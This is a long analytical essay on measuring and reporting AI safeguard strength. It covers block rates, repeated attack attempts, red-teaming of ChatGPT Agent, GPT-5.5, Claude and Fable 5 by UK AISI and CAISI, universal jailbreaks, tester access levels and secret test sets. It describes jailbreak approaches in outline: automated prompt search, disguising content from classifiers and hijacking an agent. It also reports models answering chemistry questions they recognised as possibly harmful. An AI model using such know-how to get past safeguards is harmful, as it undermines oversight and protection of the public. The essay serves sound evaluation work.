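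That correlation is invented, but effects this large do occur. Miller analysed a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the similarity between questions about the same passage tripled the standard error, so the test was about as informative as 1,000 independent questions. He recommends reporting the number of groups next to the number of questions. For a safeguard test, that means reporting the number of templates, and preferably the misses for each one. Ten misses spread over ten templates suggest that the safeguard has small weaknesses throughout, whereas ten misses from a single template suggest one specific weakness that the developer may be able to fix.

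Similarity between samples can also help. Miller recommends comparing two models by giving both the same questions and comparing their results question by question, and the same applies to an old and a new classifier. Suppose a tester sends both classifiers the same 300 independent requests. The old one misses nine, and the new one misses only three of those nine, so the new one does better on six requests and worse on none. If the two were equally good, all six differences would favour the same classifier only about 3% of the time. If the nine misses and the three misses came from two separate sets of 300, the evidence would be much weaker, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about 15% of the time. If CAISI ran Fable 5's old and new safeguards on the same requests, even a fairly small test could have shown whether the new ones were better.

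### What happens when attackers try again

A block rate usually describes a single try, but attackers can make many. If each try has a 1% chance of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − 0.99^K, which is 63% for 100 tries. Under these assumptions, a patient attacker is more likely than not to get through in an afternoon, even though many people would read "99% blocked" as near-certain protection.

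Real tries are not independent, however, and two very different products can have the same block rate. In one, every wording has a 1% chance of getting through each time someone sends it. In the other, one wording in 100 always works and the other 99 never do. An attacker who sends a single wording 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding against the first product but only a 1% chance against the second. If he changes the wording each time, his chance against the second product also rises to about 63%, and once he finds the wording that works, he can reuse it and pass it on to others.

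Chouldechova and colleagues showed this effect in an experiment with two older Llama 2 models. They sent 100 harmful prompts under 49 settings, some of which made the models' answers more random, and collected 49 answers for each prompt and setting. Around 20% of single tries succeeded under nearly all settings. But as the answers became more random, more prompts succeeded at least once in 49 tries, because prompts that had almost never worked now worked occasionally. Two settings with the same single-try block rate could therefore offer very different protection against a persistent user.

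Unequal numbers of tries can also distort comparisons. The same paper criticises a study that reported 89% success for its own jailbreak, which was allowed 392 answers per prompt, and 31% for a rival, which was allowed only one. A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 independent tries.

In UK AISI's 2024 tests, the figures for the same models varied widely depending on whether and how often the researchers attacked them. With no attack, the models complied with 8% to 28% of the harmful questions the institute had written, according to Data Phoenix's *AISI finds leading LLMs are still vulnerable to jailbreaking*. With one attempt at an attack, they complied with 56% to 100%. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* reports 90% to 100% when the researchers repeated the same attack patterns five times.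 Those models are long out of date, but a more recent result also depends on the number of attempts. According to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), sophisticated attackers with ten attempts got past safeguards about half the time. A safeguard that stopped 93% of single attempts would produce that result if the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed.

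Attackers learn from each refusal, so their later tries are more likely to succeed than the first. But a developer that monitors accounts may suspend them long before the hundredth try. A test that sends each request once, from an account exempt from monitoring, captures neither effect. Testers can at least report how many times they tried each request and how often it succeeded, so that readers can distinguish a safeguard that fails at random from one that always fails on a few requests.

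### Why harmless requests belong in the test

Because harmful requests are rare in ordinary use, most of the requests a classifier blocks can be harmless, even if its block rate is high. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier has a block rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%. Out of a million requests, 100 are harmful, and the classifier blocks 99 of them. It also blocks 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, which is 9,999. Of the 10,098 requests it blocks, fewer than 1 in 100 are harmful.

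If the developer only passes blocked requests to a weaker model, this may be tolerable. If staff review them to decide which accounts to suspend, they have to read about 100 innocent requests for every harmful one. To make half of the blocked requests harmful, the developer would need to cut the false positive rate to about 0.01%. Outsiders generally can't estimate how rare harmful requests are, so they need the developer's estimate from its traffic as well as the two rates.

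The two rates must also come from the same version of the classifier at the same setting. A classifier typically gives each request a score and blocks those that score above a threshold chosen by the developer. Lowering the threshold raises both the block rate and the false positive rate. A developer could truthfully report the block rate at a strict setting and the false positive rate at a lenient one, even though no product that users get would have both rates.

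### Known techniques and new ones

A block rate describes only the techniques in the test set, even when the sample is large, the grading is careful and the false positive rate is low. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 independent harmful requests, 950 are variants of a jailbreak that the developer has already trained its classifier to catch. The classifier stops 949 of these, and it stops 41 of the other 50, which use techniques the developer has never seen. The overall block rate is 99%, but the rate for the new techniques is 82%. Because there are only 50 such requests, the true miss rate for them could be anywhere from about 9% to 31%. An attacker who knows the old jailbreak has been fixed will use something else, so the results for the new techniques are the better guide to what he can achieve.

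Developers need to test variants of a known technique. A classifier that has only memorised the original wording will miss the technique when the language or programming task changes, so a high block rate on such variants shows that the repair covers more than the original wording.

To estimate how well a classifier handles new techniques, a tester can withhold some techniques from the developer until the classifier is final, or use techniques that researchers found after that date. The estimate depends on how many techniques the tester uses. A thousand requests that all use one new jailbreak are still a sample of only one new technique, though they are a large sample of requests using that jailbreak. Separate results for each technique help readers see how many were tested. In their joint report on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) gave separate results for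 one known attack, for attacks using agents and for other public attacks.

The estimate also goes out of date. UK AISI advises developers to reassess their safeguards regularly because new jailbreaks keep appearing, and a block rate without a date leaves readers unsure which jailbreaks it covers. A list written in advance can include only techniques that somebody already knows, so a tester has to employ people to look for others.

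## Tests by expert attackers, and the system they are given

Testing a safeguard with a fixed list of requests understates the risk from attackers who adapt after each refusal. The block rate averages over the safeguard's strong and weak spots, but an attacker needs only one weak spot and can keep searching until he finds it.

The tests of GPT-5.5 show how much the results of the two methods can differ. OpenAI tested how well the model followed company policy on cybersecurity requests kept out of its training, and deliberately picked hard cases. It reported in April 2026 that the model scored 92.8% on requests from real use and 97.5% on invented ones. These scores appear in the model's system card, the document that a developer publishes about a model's tests and safeguards. UK AISI's experts then spent six hours developing a universal jailbreak that got the model to give forbidden answers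 to every malicious cyber request OpenAI had given them.

The two results aren't strictly comparable. OpenAI's lists included harmless requests and tested only the model's trained behaviour, whereas AISI attacked the product's cyber safeguards more broadly. The second difference makes the contrast sharper, because extra layers of protection should have made AISI's job harder.

### What defines a red-teaming exercise

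In red teaming, expert attackers search for ways around the safeguards instead of working through a fixed list of tests. How useful the result is depends on the attackers' goal, what they knew at the start, what access they had, how many attempts they made, when they stopped and what they found.

The goal attackers are given determines what they work on. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited researchers to find one prompt that would make ChatGPT Agent answer all ten biological and chemical safety questions. A year later, OpenAI (2026) turned a successor to that contest into a standing private programme and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Someone competing for that money has little reason to report a prompt that works on only one question, though OpenAI says it may pay smaller sums for partial success.

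An attacker's starting knowledge includes both skill at jailbreaking and knowledge of the subject, and few people have both. For ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI disclosed that two virologists from the testing organisation SecureBio, with six and ten years of laboratory experience with dangerous viruses, attacked the system for about ten hours. Most reports give less detail than this. But SecureBio used a helpful-only version, so its test provides little evidence about the safeguards on the public product.

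Software now makes many of the attempts, so they are hard to count, and a report that gives only the hours people worked can leave out most of the effort. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes UK AISI's red team responding to a refusal with a program that sends thousands of prompts to the model until it gives a recipe for a lethal mixture. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced an automated method for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of chip time, or about 80 years on a single chip, to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6.

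The stopping rule matters because a team that stops at its first success doesn't learn how many other weaknesses there are. If the team finds nothing, readers need to know whether it stopped because it ran out of ideas or because the product's launch date arrived.

The share of attacks that succeed can also mislead. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI's red team plan*, 16 researchers with relevant doctorates submitted 110 attacks on ChatGPT Agent, and 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. This doesn't mean the safeguards stop 85% of expert attacks, because the researchers chose what to try and several of their attacks may have been versions of one idea. It is more useful to know how many separate weaknesses they found and how much harmful help each one gave.

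A tester can publish all of this without describing a single technique.

### UK AISI's five steps

Red teaming is one kind of evidence among several, and in February 2025 UK AISI proposed a procedure for putting the evidence together. It addressed the procedure to developers:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve. The developer takes a rule for users, such as a ban on malicious cyberattacks, and turns it into a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from carrying them out.
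2. List the safeguards. Some stop a person who has access to the system from getting harmful help, some keep malicious people from getting access at all, and some keep the others working over time. Protection against theft of the model is a separate matter.
3. Gather evidence. Red teamers can attack the whole system or one component, and the developer can add results from fixed test sets and automated attacks. Outsiders should either collect some of the evidence or review what the developer collected.
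4. Plan regular reassessment, with better methods as they become available.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are enough. The developer writes a justification that the safeguards meet the requirement and will go on meeting it, shows it to third parties for criticism, and if possible publishes a redacted version.

The fifth step is the most valuable to outsiders because it requires the developer to connect its evidence to its claim. Anthropic's post on Fable 5 contains a general aim, to prevent "uniquely dangerous behaviors", and a favourable verdict, but very little to connect them. A weakness of the procedure is that AISI sets no pass mark in its summary of the steps, and the developer judges whether its own evidence is sufficient.

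### The joint tests of 2025

The fullest public accounts of government red teaming are two posts that AI developers published on 12 September 2025. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) is about its Constitutional Classifiers, the system that screens conversations for jailbreaks and harmful content. CAISI and UK AISI tested successive versions of the system on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, some of them before release.

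Anthropic gave the testers models at every level of protection, from none to the full set, so that they could develop an attack on an easy target and then adapt it to harder ones. Testers could also score a jailbreak by comparing the answers it produced with the unprotected model's, which showed how much harmful help the jailbreak gave. Anthropic also gave them descriptions of the safeguards' design, a record of known weaknesses, and its detailed content policy, including specific prohibited requests and the criteria for judging answers.

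Testers could also see the classifiers' scores as they worked. An attacker can use the scores to tell whether his last change brought him closer to success, which he can't learn from a refusal alone.

The government teams found ways to mislead the classifiers about the text they were processing and to disguise harmful content so that the classifiers did not detect it. They also built a program that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic fixed some of these faults individually. After one universal jailbreak, it redesigned the safeguards because it judged that a patch would leave similar attacks open. It was still using the program's jailbreak to improve the safeguards when it published the post.

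OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes two projects. In one, UK AISI began attacking the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 in May 2025. It received prototypes of the safeguards, helpful-only models and OpenAI's internal policy guidance. It could also read the reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations, and OpenAI switched off individual safeguards so that AISI could probe the rest. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. In response, OpenAI changed the product and how it enforces its policies, and trained its classifiers further. Testing the classifier alone would have missed the faults in how OpenAI had connected the parts of the system, which allowed malicious content in or out without any check by the moderation system.

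In the other project, CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer and log into websites for its user. CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker. It then combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken over the computer systems the agent was using in that session and impersonated the user on other sites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. This work is valuable for protecting users from outsiders, but we learn little from it about how well the product resists a malicious user.

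According to OpenAI, UK AISI also concluded that by the end of testing, finding a universal attack that got past the whole moderation system took sophisticated techniques and triggered a large number of warnings. UK AISI inferred that OpenAI's monitoring would probably have led to a ban. This is plausible, but the test couldn't confirm it because OpenAI had switched off account bans for the testers. Nobody observed how many warnings would have led to a ban, or how far an attacker would have got by then.

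The governments' own statements add almost nothing to these accounts. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies provided non-public tools and details of their safeguards and refers readers to the companies for the findings. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) also leaves the details to the companies' posts.

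### Grades of access

Evaluators may get only the public interface, as GAO's investigators did, or they may also get versions with safeguards removed, and possibly the developer's internal documents and live data. Their access affects what a result means. If experts with deep access fail to break a safeguard, an attacker who has only the public product will probably fail too. If the experts succeed, the attacker may still fail without the help they had. OpenAI makes this point about AISI's findings, some of which would have been much harder to reach from outside. When testers have only public access, anyone might be able to repeat a success, but a failure may mean only that the testers needed more time.

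Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, propose a common vocabulary for these grades. Their paper for RUSI, a British defence and security institute, draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, and Google supported the project. It adopts three levels from earlier research:

| Level | What the evaluator can do or see |
|---|---|
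| AL1 (black box) | Send requests and read answers, with basic documentation |
| AL2 (grey box) | See some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to words; retrain it on other data; read more detailed documents on training and safeguards |
| AL3 (white box) | Inspect the whole model, its training data and the developer's internal findings and security design |

Deeper access makes for better tests, but it also means a thief could steal more and a careless evaluator could leak more. In 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the complete model soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues rate the severity of seven security risks for each type of access. The risks include theft of the model, stolen passwords, and accounts that stay open after a test has ended. The paper matches these risks with technical, procedural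 and contractual controls, such as giving evaluators only the access they need, for a limited time. It assigns each control to the developer, the evaluator or both.

The paper asks developers and evaluators to agree on terms and levels of access, set shared standards for secure access, and revise both as threats change. Agreed terms would help. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to give independent evaluators "sufficient access", but Hurel and colleagues point out that nobody has settled what that requires.

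They also argue against treating black-box access as safe and white-box access as dangerous. Someone who can only ask the model questions may collect enough answers to train a copy of it. A developer that refuses deeper access on security grounds therefore reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, and an outsider can reasonably ask which specific risk the refusal addresses.

The paper leaves out government regulators, and no single level fits the 2025 tests well. UK AISI read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitors, which resembles AL2, and learned details of the safeguards' design, which is closer to AL3, but neither company reported giving it the model itself. The levels also don't cover account bans, which OpenAI switched off for the tests and which would have mattered a great deal to a real attacker. A test report should therefore list each thing the testers received, which would reveal nothing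 about how to attack the product.

### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute measures the strength of safeguards by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) says the institute has found one for every system it has tested. To count, a jailbreak must reliably produce forbidden answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

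Its best-known figures compare two leading systems released six months apart. Expert attackers took ten minutes to break the first system's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours to break the second's. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies (2025), who leads the institute's red team, gives further examples but calls attack time "a pretty rough metric". The newest precise figure appears to be for GPT-5.5.

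| System and type of request | Expert time | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier of two leading systems, biological misuse | 10 minutes | AI Security Institute |
| Later of the two, biological misuse | Over 7 hours | AI Security Institute |
| One model, biological misuse | About 5 hours | Davies |
| The same model, other harmful requests | About 10 minutes | Davies |
| Recent models from two providers | About 30 minutes and 5 hours | Davies |
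| GPT-5.5, cyberattacks (April 2026) | 6 hours | OpenAI |

Differences between safeguards within a single period are almost as large as the improvement over time. Davies attributes them to how much a company has put into defending a particular product against particular requests. A model's general ability matters little. In data from a public attack competition, the AI Security Institute found that a model's score on a science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, are especially hard to defend because users can cheaply train away the refusals and switch off the classifiers.

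One pair of systems is therefore a misleading measure of general progress. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the increase from ten minutes to seven hours as "a roughly 40-fold improvement" between "model generations". The institute itself wrote that progress can look rapid or very muted depending on the systems and requests measured.

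Chance also affects how long a single search takes. Suppose, for simplicity, that every minute of work on a given system has the same chance of success. Two equally strong systems would then produce times as far apart as ten minutes and seven hours only about 5% of the time, so the system that took seven hours was probably harder to break. But its average time could be anywhere from about the same as the other system's to over 1,600 times as long. Several teams working separately on the same system would narrow that range.

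The time also depends on what attackers already know. The ten-minute attack was already public, whereas the seven-hour attack was new, so seven hours is the time the first expert needed. Once someone shares that attack, others will need only minutes, unless the developer has fixed the weakness. The institute expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack, but it did not measure this.

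### When nobody finds a universal jailbreak

"No universal jailbreak found" can describe an excellent safeguard or a feeble search. Under the same simple assumption, the chance of finding nothing depends on the hours worked, T, and the average time needed, μ:

chance of finding nothing = e^(−T ÷ μ)

If testers find nothing in ten hours, the average time needed to get past the safeguard could still be as short as about three hours and twenty minutes, because a safeguard that weak would survive a ten-hour search 5% of the time. If they find nothing in 1,000 hours, the average could be as short as about 330 hours. Ten attackers working eight hours a day would put in that much time in just over four days.

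Some hours of testing reveal more than others, however. Over 1,000 hours of testing in Anthropic's bounty programme for Fable 5 produced no universal jailbreak, yet UK AISI made progress towards one in a brief first test, probably because its testers were more skilled or had better access. A thousand hours in which many people try the same beginners' tricks may reveal less than one good day of work by a specialist team.

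Definitions of a universal jailbreak also differ. For Anthropic, it unblocks "an entire class of harmful behaviors". OpenAI's bounty required one prompt that got the model to answer all ten questions. A prompt that got only nine answers would not count, and OpenAI could truthfully announce that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. AISI's definition adds a standard for the quality of the answers. Davies requires that the technique help a user through a harmful process that takes many exchanges with the model, which excludes a technique that works once and then fails.

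On 30 June 2026 Anthropic wrote that nobody had yet discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. It did not say how long testers had tried, how skilled they were or what access they had. According to CNAS, AISI already had a jailbreak that worked in both single exchanges and multi-step tasks. Both statements can be true if the jailbreak covered too few kinds of request to meet Anthropic's definition of universal, but readers cannot check this without knowing which requests AISI tried.

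### Scoring how serious a jailbreak is

Most jailbreaks are not universal. If a company and a government disagree about how much a narrow one matters, the model can be banned, as Fable 5 was. In the post announcing the model's return, Anthropic proposed scoring each jailbreak on four criteria and said it was developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The first two criteria cover what the attacker gains, and the other two cover how soon the jailbreak could cause harm.

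| Criterion | Low score | High score | What an outsider would need to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools give the same help | Even experts work significantly faster | Results on the same tasks from the jailbroken model, the unprotected model and rival products |
| Breadth | It works for a narrow target | It works for many targets or techniques | A list of every kind of task tried, including failures |
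| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try | The number of tries, the success rate and the skill of the person trying |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is already online | Who found it, when, and whether others found it independently |

Amazon's bypass shows why the separate scores matter. Its capability gain was low on Anthropic's evidence, because weaker models did the same tasks. But if Moussouris is right that the prompts were ordinary requests from defenders, the bypass was easy to use and probably easy to find. Averaging the four scores would make it look fairly serious. It would look trivial under a rule that counted any jailbreak as minor if it gave attackers nothing new, whatever its other scores. Anthropic's June proposal contains no rule for combining the scores, though the company promised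 more detail.

Capability gain is also the hardest criterion for outsiders to check, because the comparison has to include tasks that weaker models fail. An independent evaluator with access to the unprotected model could choose such tasks and test whether the jailbreak worked on them. The evaluator could then publish the kinds of task, the number of tries and the scores, and share the jailbreak only with the developer and perhaps a second laboratory.

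Scores also need a date because they can change. A jailbreak that only a specialist could find becomes highly discoverable as soon as someone posts it online, and its capability gain falls when a rival developer releases an equally capable model without safeguards.

### Which system the testers attacked

Even a careful red-teaming report can describe a version of a product that nobody uses, because a name like "Fable 5" or "GPT-5.5" refers to a system whose parts change. These parts include a checkpoint (one saved version of the model from its training), the classifiers, their thresholds, and the rules for what happens to a blocked request. If the developer changes any of them, the test result may no longer apply.

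After UK AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI made several updates to them and gave AISI a new version, but a configuration problem in that version prevented AISI from verifying the final safeguards. OpenAI states that the final version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak that its other outside testers had found and confirmed. That shows OpenAI had fixed known attacks, but it is unknown how long AISI's experts would have needed to find another one.

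A system can also change in the middle of a test. While SecureBio was testing ChatGPT Agent, the agent apparently stopped running long series of searches and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning. On the questions SecureBio was then using, it did worse than o3, an older OpenAI model. SecureBio noticed because the difference was obvious. If a developer had moved a classifier's threshold instead, the testers might have seen only a few more refusals than the day before.

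Fable 5's fallback caused a different problem for independent testers, who were trying to measure what the model could do. In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged request went automatically to Opus 4.8. Testers who connected through the API, the interface for programmers, got a refusal unless they had turned the fallback on. They had to decide whether to measure Fable 5 alone or together with Opus 4.8. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* compares their choices, including those of the testing company Vals AI, which scored the model both ways. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 came second with 93% when Opus 4.8 could answer the questions it refused. When Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure, Fable 5 came 94th with 56%. On Vals AI's overall index, the two methods differed by less than a quarter of a percentage point, so anyone who looked only at the average would have missed the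 problem.

The same choice arises in a safeguard test. Suppose a classifier stops 99 of 100 harmful requests and passes them to a weaker model as a fallback, which answers 30 of them. The block rate is 99%, but the user gets up to 31 harmful answers. On an interface without the fallback, the block rate is still 99%, but the user gets at most one. Testers should report which interface they used, whether the fallback was on, and how many harmful answers the two models gave in total.

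Outsiders can match a test to a product only if the tester publishes which model checkpoint was tested, the version and settings of each classifier, how blocked requests were handled, any exemptions for the testers' accounts, and the test dates. The developer also needs to state whether the public product was the same as the tested system, and to announce later changes. An attacker would learn very little from version labels and dates. Exact thresholds might be more useful to an attacker, but the developer could give each combination of settings a label and publish only the label.

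The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning with a private set of puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because doing so would have given Anthropic the puzzles. Anthropic required all users to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days.

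## Why test sets are kept secret and what secrecy costs

Government testers keep their test sets secret, as the ARC Prize Foundation does. UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) states that details of its methodology "are kept confidential to prevent the risk of manipulation if revealed". The institute aims to publish some of its results but withholds proprietary, sensitive and national security information. It has also cited the sensitivity of its work as a reason for not publishing the full scope of its methods.

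### The case for secrecy

Suppose a tester publishes 1,000 harmful requests, and the developer adds all 1,000 to a list of texts to block. The block rate on that test is now 100%, but the product is no safer against anyone who words a request differently. Few companies would do anything so crude, but engineers can cause a milder form of the same problem without meaning to. If they run the public test, fix the failures they see and repeat this a few times, the score improves more than the safeguard does.

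The same argument applies to scoring, which may be why AISI mentioned its methodology as well as its questions. If a developer knew that the grader counted any answer containing an apology as a refusal, it could train its model to apologise first, and the score would improve whatever the model said next.

A published test set can also end up in a model's training data by accident. Developers train models on text from the web, where people who discuss a test quote its requests and often call them harmful. A model trained on those pages will probably refuse these requests more readily than new ones. OpenAI found such leaks in February 2026, when its audit of SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, showed that leading models had been trained on some of the problems.

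Criminals might also learn from a test set. A question about one particular step can reveal that specialists consider that step the hard one, although a plain request such as "How do I make a nerve agent?" reveals nothing. Anyone can copy a working jailbreak, and it may still work on a rival's product even if the developer has blocked it. GAO withheld both its prompts and its methods of getting past safeguards, according to MeriTalk. The answer key is often the most dangerous part of a test set, because a list of what a full answer about weapons contains could be close to a recipe.

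Finally, some tests draw on classified information. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI's 2026 agreements allow for this, and that experts from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. A question based on intelligence reports may show what the government knows about a foreign weapons programme, or how it found out. An official without the power to declassify that material cannot publish the question.

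### DualChem, a secret test with a published description

On 28 October 2026, Scale AI announced DualChem, the set of 600 chemistry questions it built with CAISI. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports that chemistry experts, most of them with advanced degrees, wrote the questions and that reviewers with PhD-level expertise checked them. The questions cover molecule design, synthesis, purification, validation and information management. CAISI and other government experts advised on the scope and categories. The questions are realistic ones that either a graduate student or someone planning an attack might ask, and none is a jailbreak.

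Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones, meaning they do better on familiar questions than on new ones. He wanted a test that no model had seen, so that people could trust the results. This reason for secrecy applies equally to tests on any subject, including harmless ones.

Scale published the number of questions, their subject areas, results for more than 30 models and a research paper. It did not announce a release of the questions, and Sehwag gave FedScoop only a general example, a question about how to synthesise a protein.

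The models answered about 50% of the questions correctly on average, and the best model answered about 67%. People with a bachelor's degree in chemistry scored about 32% without a model's help and 48% with it. The models often recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose and then answered it anyway. Sehwag expected the models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

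She concludes that refusals alone may not be enough protection in such cases. This worry is reasonable, but how serious it is depends on the questions. If most of them cover things chemistry students need to know, a model is right to answer most of them. If many concern steps that matter mainly for weapons, the answers are safeguard failures. An outsider who could read even 20 randomly chosen questions could judge much better which is the case.

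Scale AI doesn't keep all its tests secret. It publicly released the materials for *DrugDiscoveryBench*, a set of 82 tasks in early drug discovery. Models can learn those tasks in training just as easily as they could learn the secret test's, so the risk of leakage can't be the only reason for keeping that test secret. Its more sensitive subject, or the government's wish for a test of its own, probably made the difference.

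### What outsiders cannot check

Outsiders who cannot read the questions cannot tell whether the answer key is right. Audits of two well-known tests suggest this is a serious problem.

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024, after software developers had checked its 500 problems. In 2026 it re-examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 82 of them (59.4%), or about one in six of the whole set, had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. The research organisation Epoch AI made FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, and keeps most of them secret. In June 2026 it published a corrected version that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems.

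Both are capability tests, so the percentages don't show how many errors a safeguard test contains. Errors also have different effects in the two kinds of test. A wrong answer key in mathematics usually lowers a good model's score, whereas badly chosen requests in a safeguard test can raise or lower the block rate.

Safeguard testers can still expect experts to make many mistakes when they write hard questions, and a single check to miss some of them. OpenAI started its audit with the problems that models kept failing. A safeguard tester who likewise reread only the requests that got through would find only the mistakes that make the product look bad, and the developer would have no reason to complain.

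Publishing a test lets outsiders check it for errors, though it doesn't guarantee that errors will be fixed quickly. SWE-bench Verified was public, so anyone who doubted a problem could look it up, yet its flaws remained for about 18 months. FrontierMath was mostly secret, so most people had to wait for Epoch to examine it, report the errors and correct them. If a government tester discovers that two fifths of its requests were faulty, outsiders will learn of it only if the tester tells them.

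A secret set can also favour one developer by accident. Suppose a tester drafts 1,000 disguised requests, and two equally strong products would each let 10% of them through, but which requests get past one product is unrelated to which get past the other. The tester has early access to product A, tries the drafts on it and keeps the 100 that get through, because the rest seem a waste of time. On the finished set, product A blocks nothing and product B blocks about 90%.

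The bias can also run the other way, because a developer that supplies the requests for its own test will tend to choose ones it has already thought about. The tester could warn readers of either problem by stating who wrote the requests and which products the writers tried them on while writing, which would take a sentence or two and wouldn't help an attacker.

### Which secrets each reason protects

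Testers may keep requests from developers to prevent them from tuning to the test, or from the public to avoid teaching attackers. When the only concern is attackers, the developer can often see everything. OpenAI supplied the malicious requests for UK AISI's attack on GPT-5.5, so they could not be hidden from OpenAI. The result was still informative because AISI's experts had to find their own way to get the model to answer. Testers also routinely give developers the jailbreaks they find so that developers can fix the weaknesses.

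The reasons also cover some parts of a test and not others:

| Part of the test | Could a developer tune to it? | Could an attacker use it? | What the tester can usually publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | Yes | Sometimes, if they point to a critical step | A random sample of the safer ones |
| Working jailbreaks | Yes | Yes | How many there were and how much help each gave |
| Answer keys | Yes | Yes | Who wrote them and how often graders agreed |
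| Categories of request | Hardly, since its own usage policy lists most of them | Rarely | The list, in broad terms where details are classified |
| Numbers of requests and misses | No | No | All of them |
| General scoring rule | Only if the rule is poor | No | The whole rule |
| Results for each category | No | Yes, while the weak spots remain | Overall results at once, details after repairs |
| Testers' hours, skill and access | No | Hardly | All of it |

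AISI's policy conflicts most directly with this table over the scoring rule, because AISI fears that developers would exploit its methods. But if a rule counts correct, complete help with a prohibited task as a miss, a developer can do well under it only by making its product give less of that help, which is the purpose of the safeguard. The apology trick works only because counting apologies is a bad way to score answers. A tester worried about such tricks would do better to improve its rule than to keep it secret, and outside critics could help improve it.

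Classified tests are harder to describe publicly. Naming a single compound in a list of categories might show what intelligence officers are worried about, and someone could combine several individually harmless facts to learn something sensitive. In such cases, the tester can use a broader label, such as "chemical weapons". A foreign government would probably learn little from being told that 12 of the 400 requests under that label got through.

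Publishing results for each category is risky for a different reason, since it can show attackers where a product's safeguards are weakest. That risk justifies delaying publication while the developer fixes the weaknesses. It is a weaker argument for never publishing, because determined attackers can find the weak subjects by trying them.

Testers already publish many of these things without apparent harm. AISI declares its methods confidential, but in the same document it reports that models' accuracy on 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. It also reports that users broke a model's safeguards immediately with basic prompting techniques, and that more sophisticated jailbreaks took a couple of hours. It did not publish the questions or the jailbreaks.

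NIST, CAISI's parent agency, does something similar. Its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* programme, which began in July 2026, tests models on data withheld from developers, but NIST has put the evaluation plan online. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reports that the programme measures capabilities and will start with models that handle both images and text. The hidden data are therefore probably not dangerous, and NIST withholds them to keep them out of training.

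Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is a closer parallel to CAISI's safeguard tests. Gray Swan, a private company, tests how well safeguards resist jailbreaks that seek help with chemical and biological weapons. It keeps its questions private but describes its methods and publishes, for each of 54 models, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. In November 2026, the figure for chemical misuse was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. Readers still have to trust Gray Swan's questions and grading, but they know what its figures measure, which isn't true of CAISI's reported verdict on Fable 5.

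CAISI's own advice also supports more openness. *NIST Seeks Input on Draft AI Benchmark Evaluation Guidance* (Smith, 2026) reports that the centre's draft guidance tells evaluators to begin by documenting what they want to measure and how they will use the results. If CAISI follows this advice in its safeguard tests, it already has a document covering some of what an outsider would first ask, and it could probably publish most of it without revealing any test requests. However, the government withholds more than test questions and answers. It has declined to release key documents about its voluntary testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

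### Splitting the set into a public and a hidden part

Testers can also publish some of the requests and hide the rest. MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops tests for AI systems, did this with AILuminate, a safety test for chatbots that it launched in December 2024. The test has 12,000 practice prompts that developers can use to prepare, and another 12,000 that MLCommons keeps hidden and uses for official scores. Both sets cover the same 12 kinds of hazard.

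Tuning a product to the practice prompts raises its official score only as far as the improvement carries over to unseen prompts. The gap between the practice and official scores shows how much of the apparent gain came from tuning. If a tester randomly splits 24,000 independent requests into equal practice and official sets, a product that blocks 99% of both should score almost the same on each. A gap of more than about a quarter of a percentage point would be hard to explain by chance.

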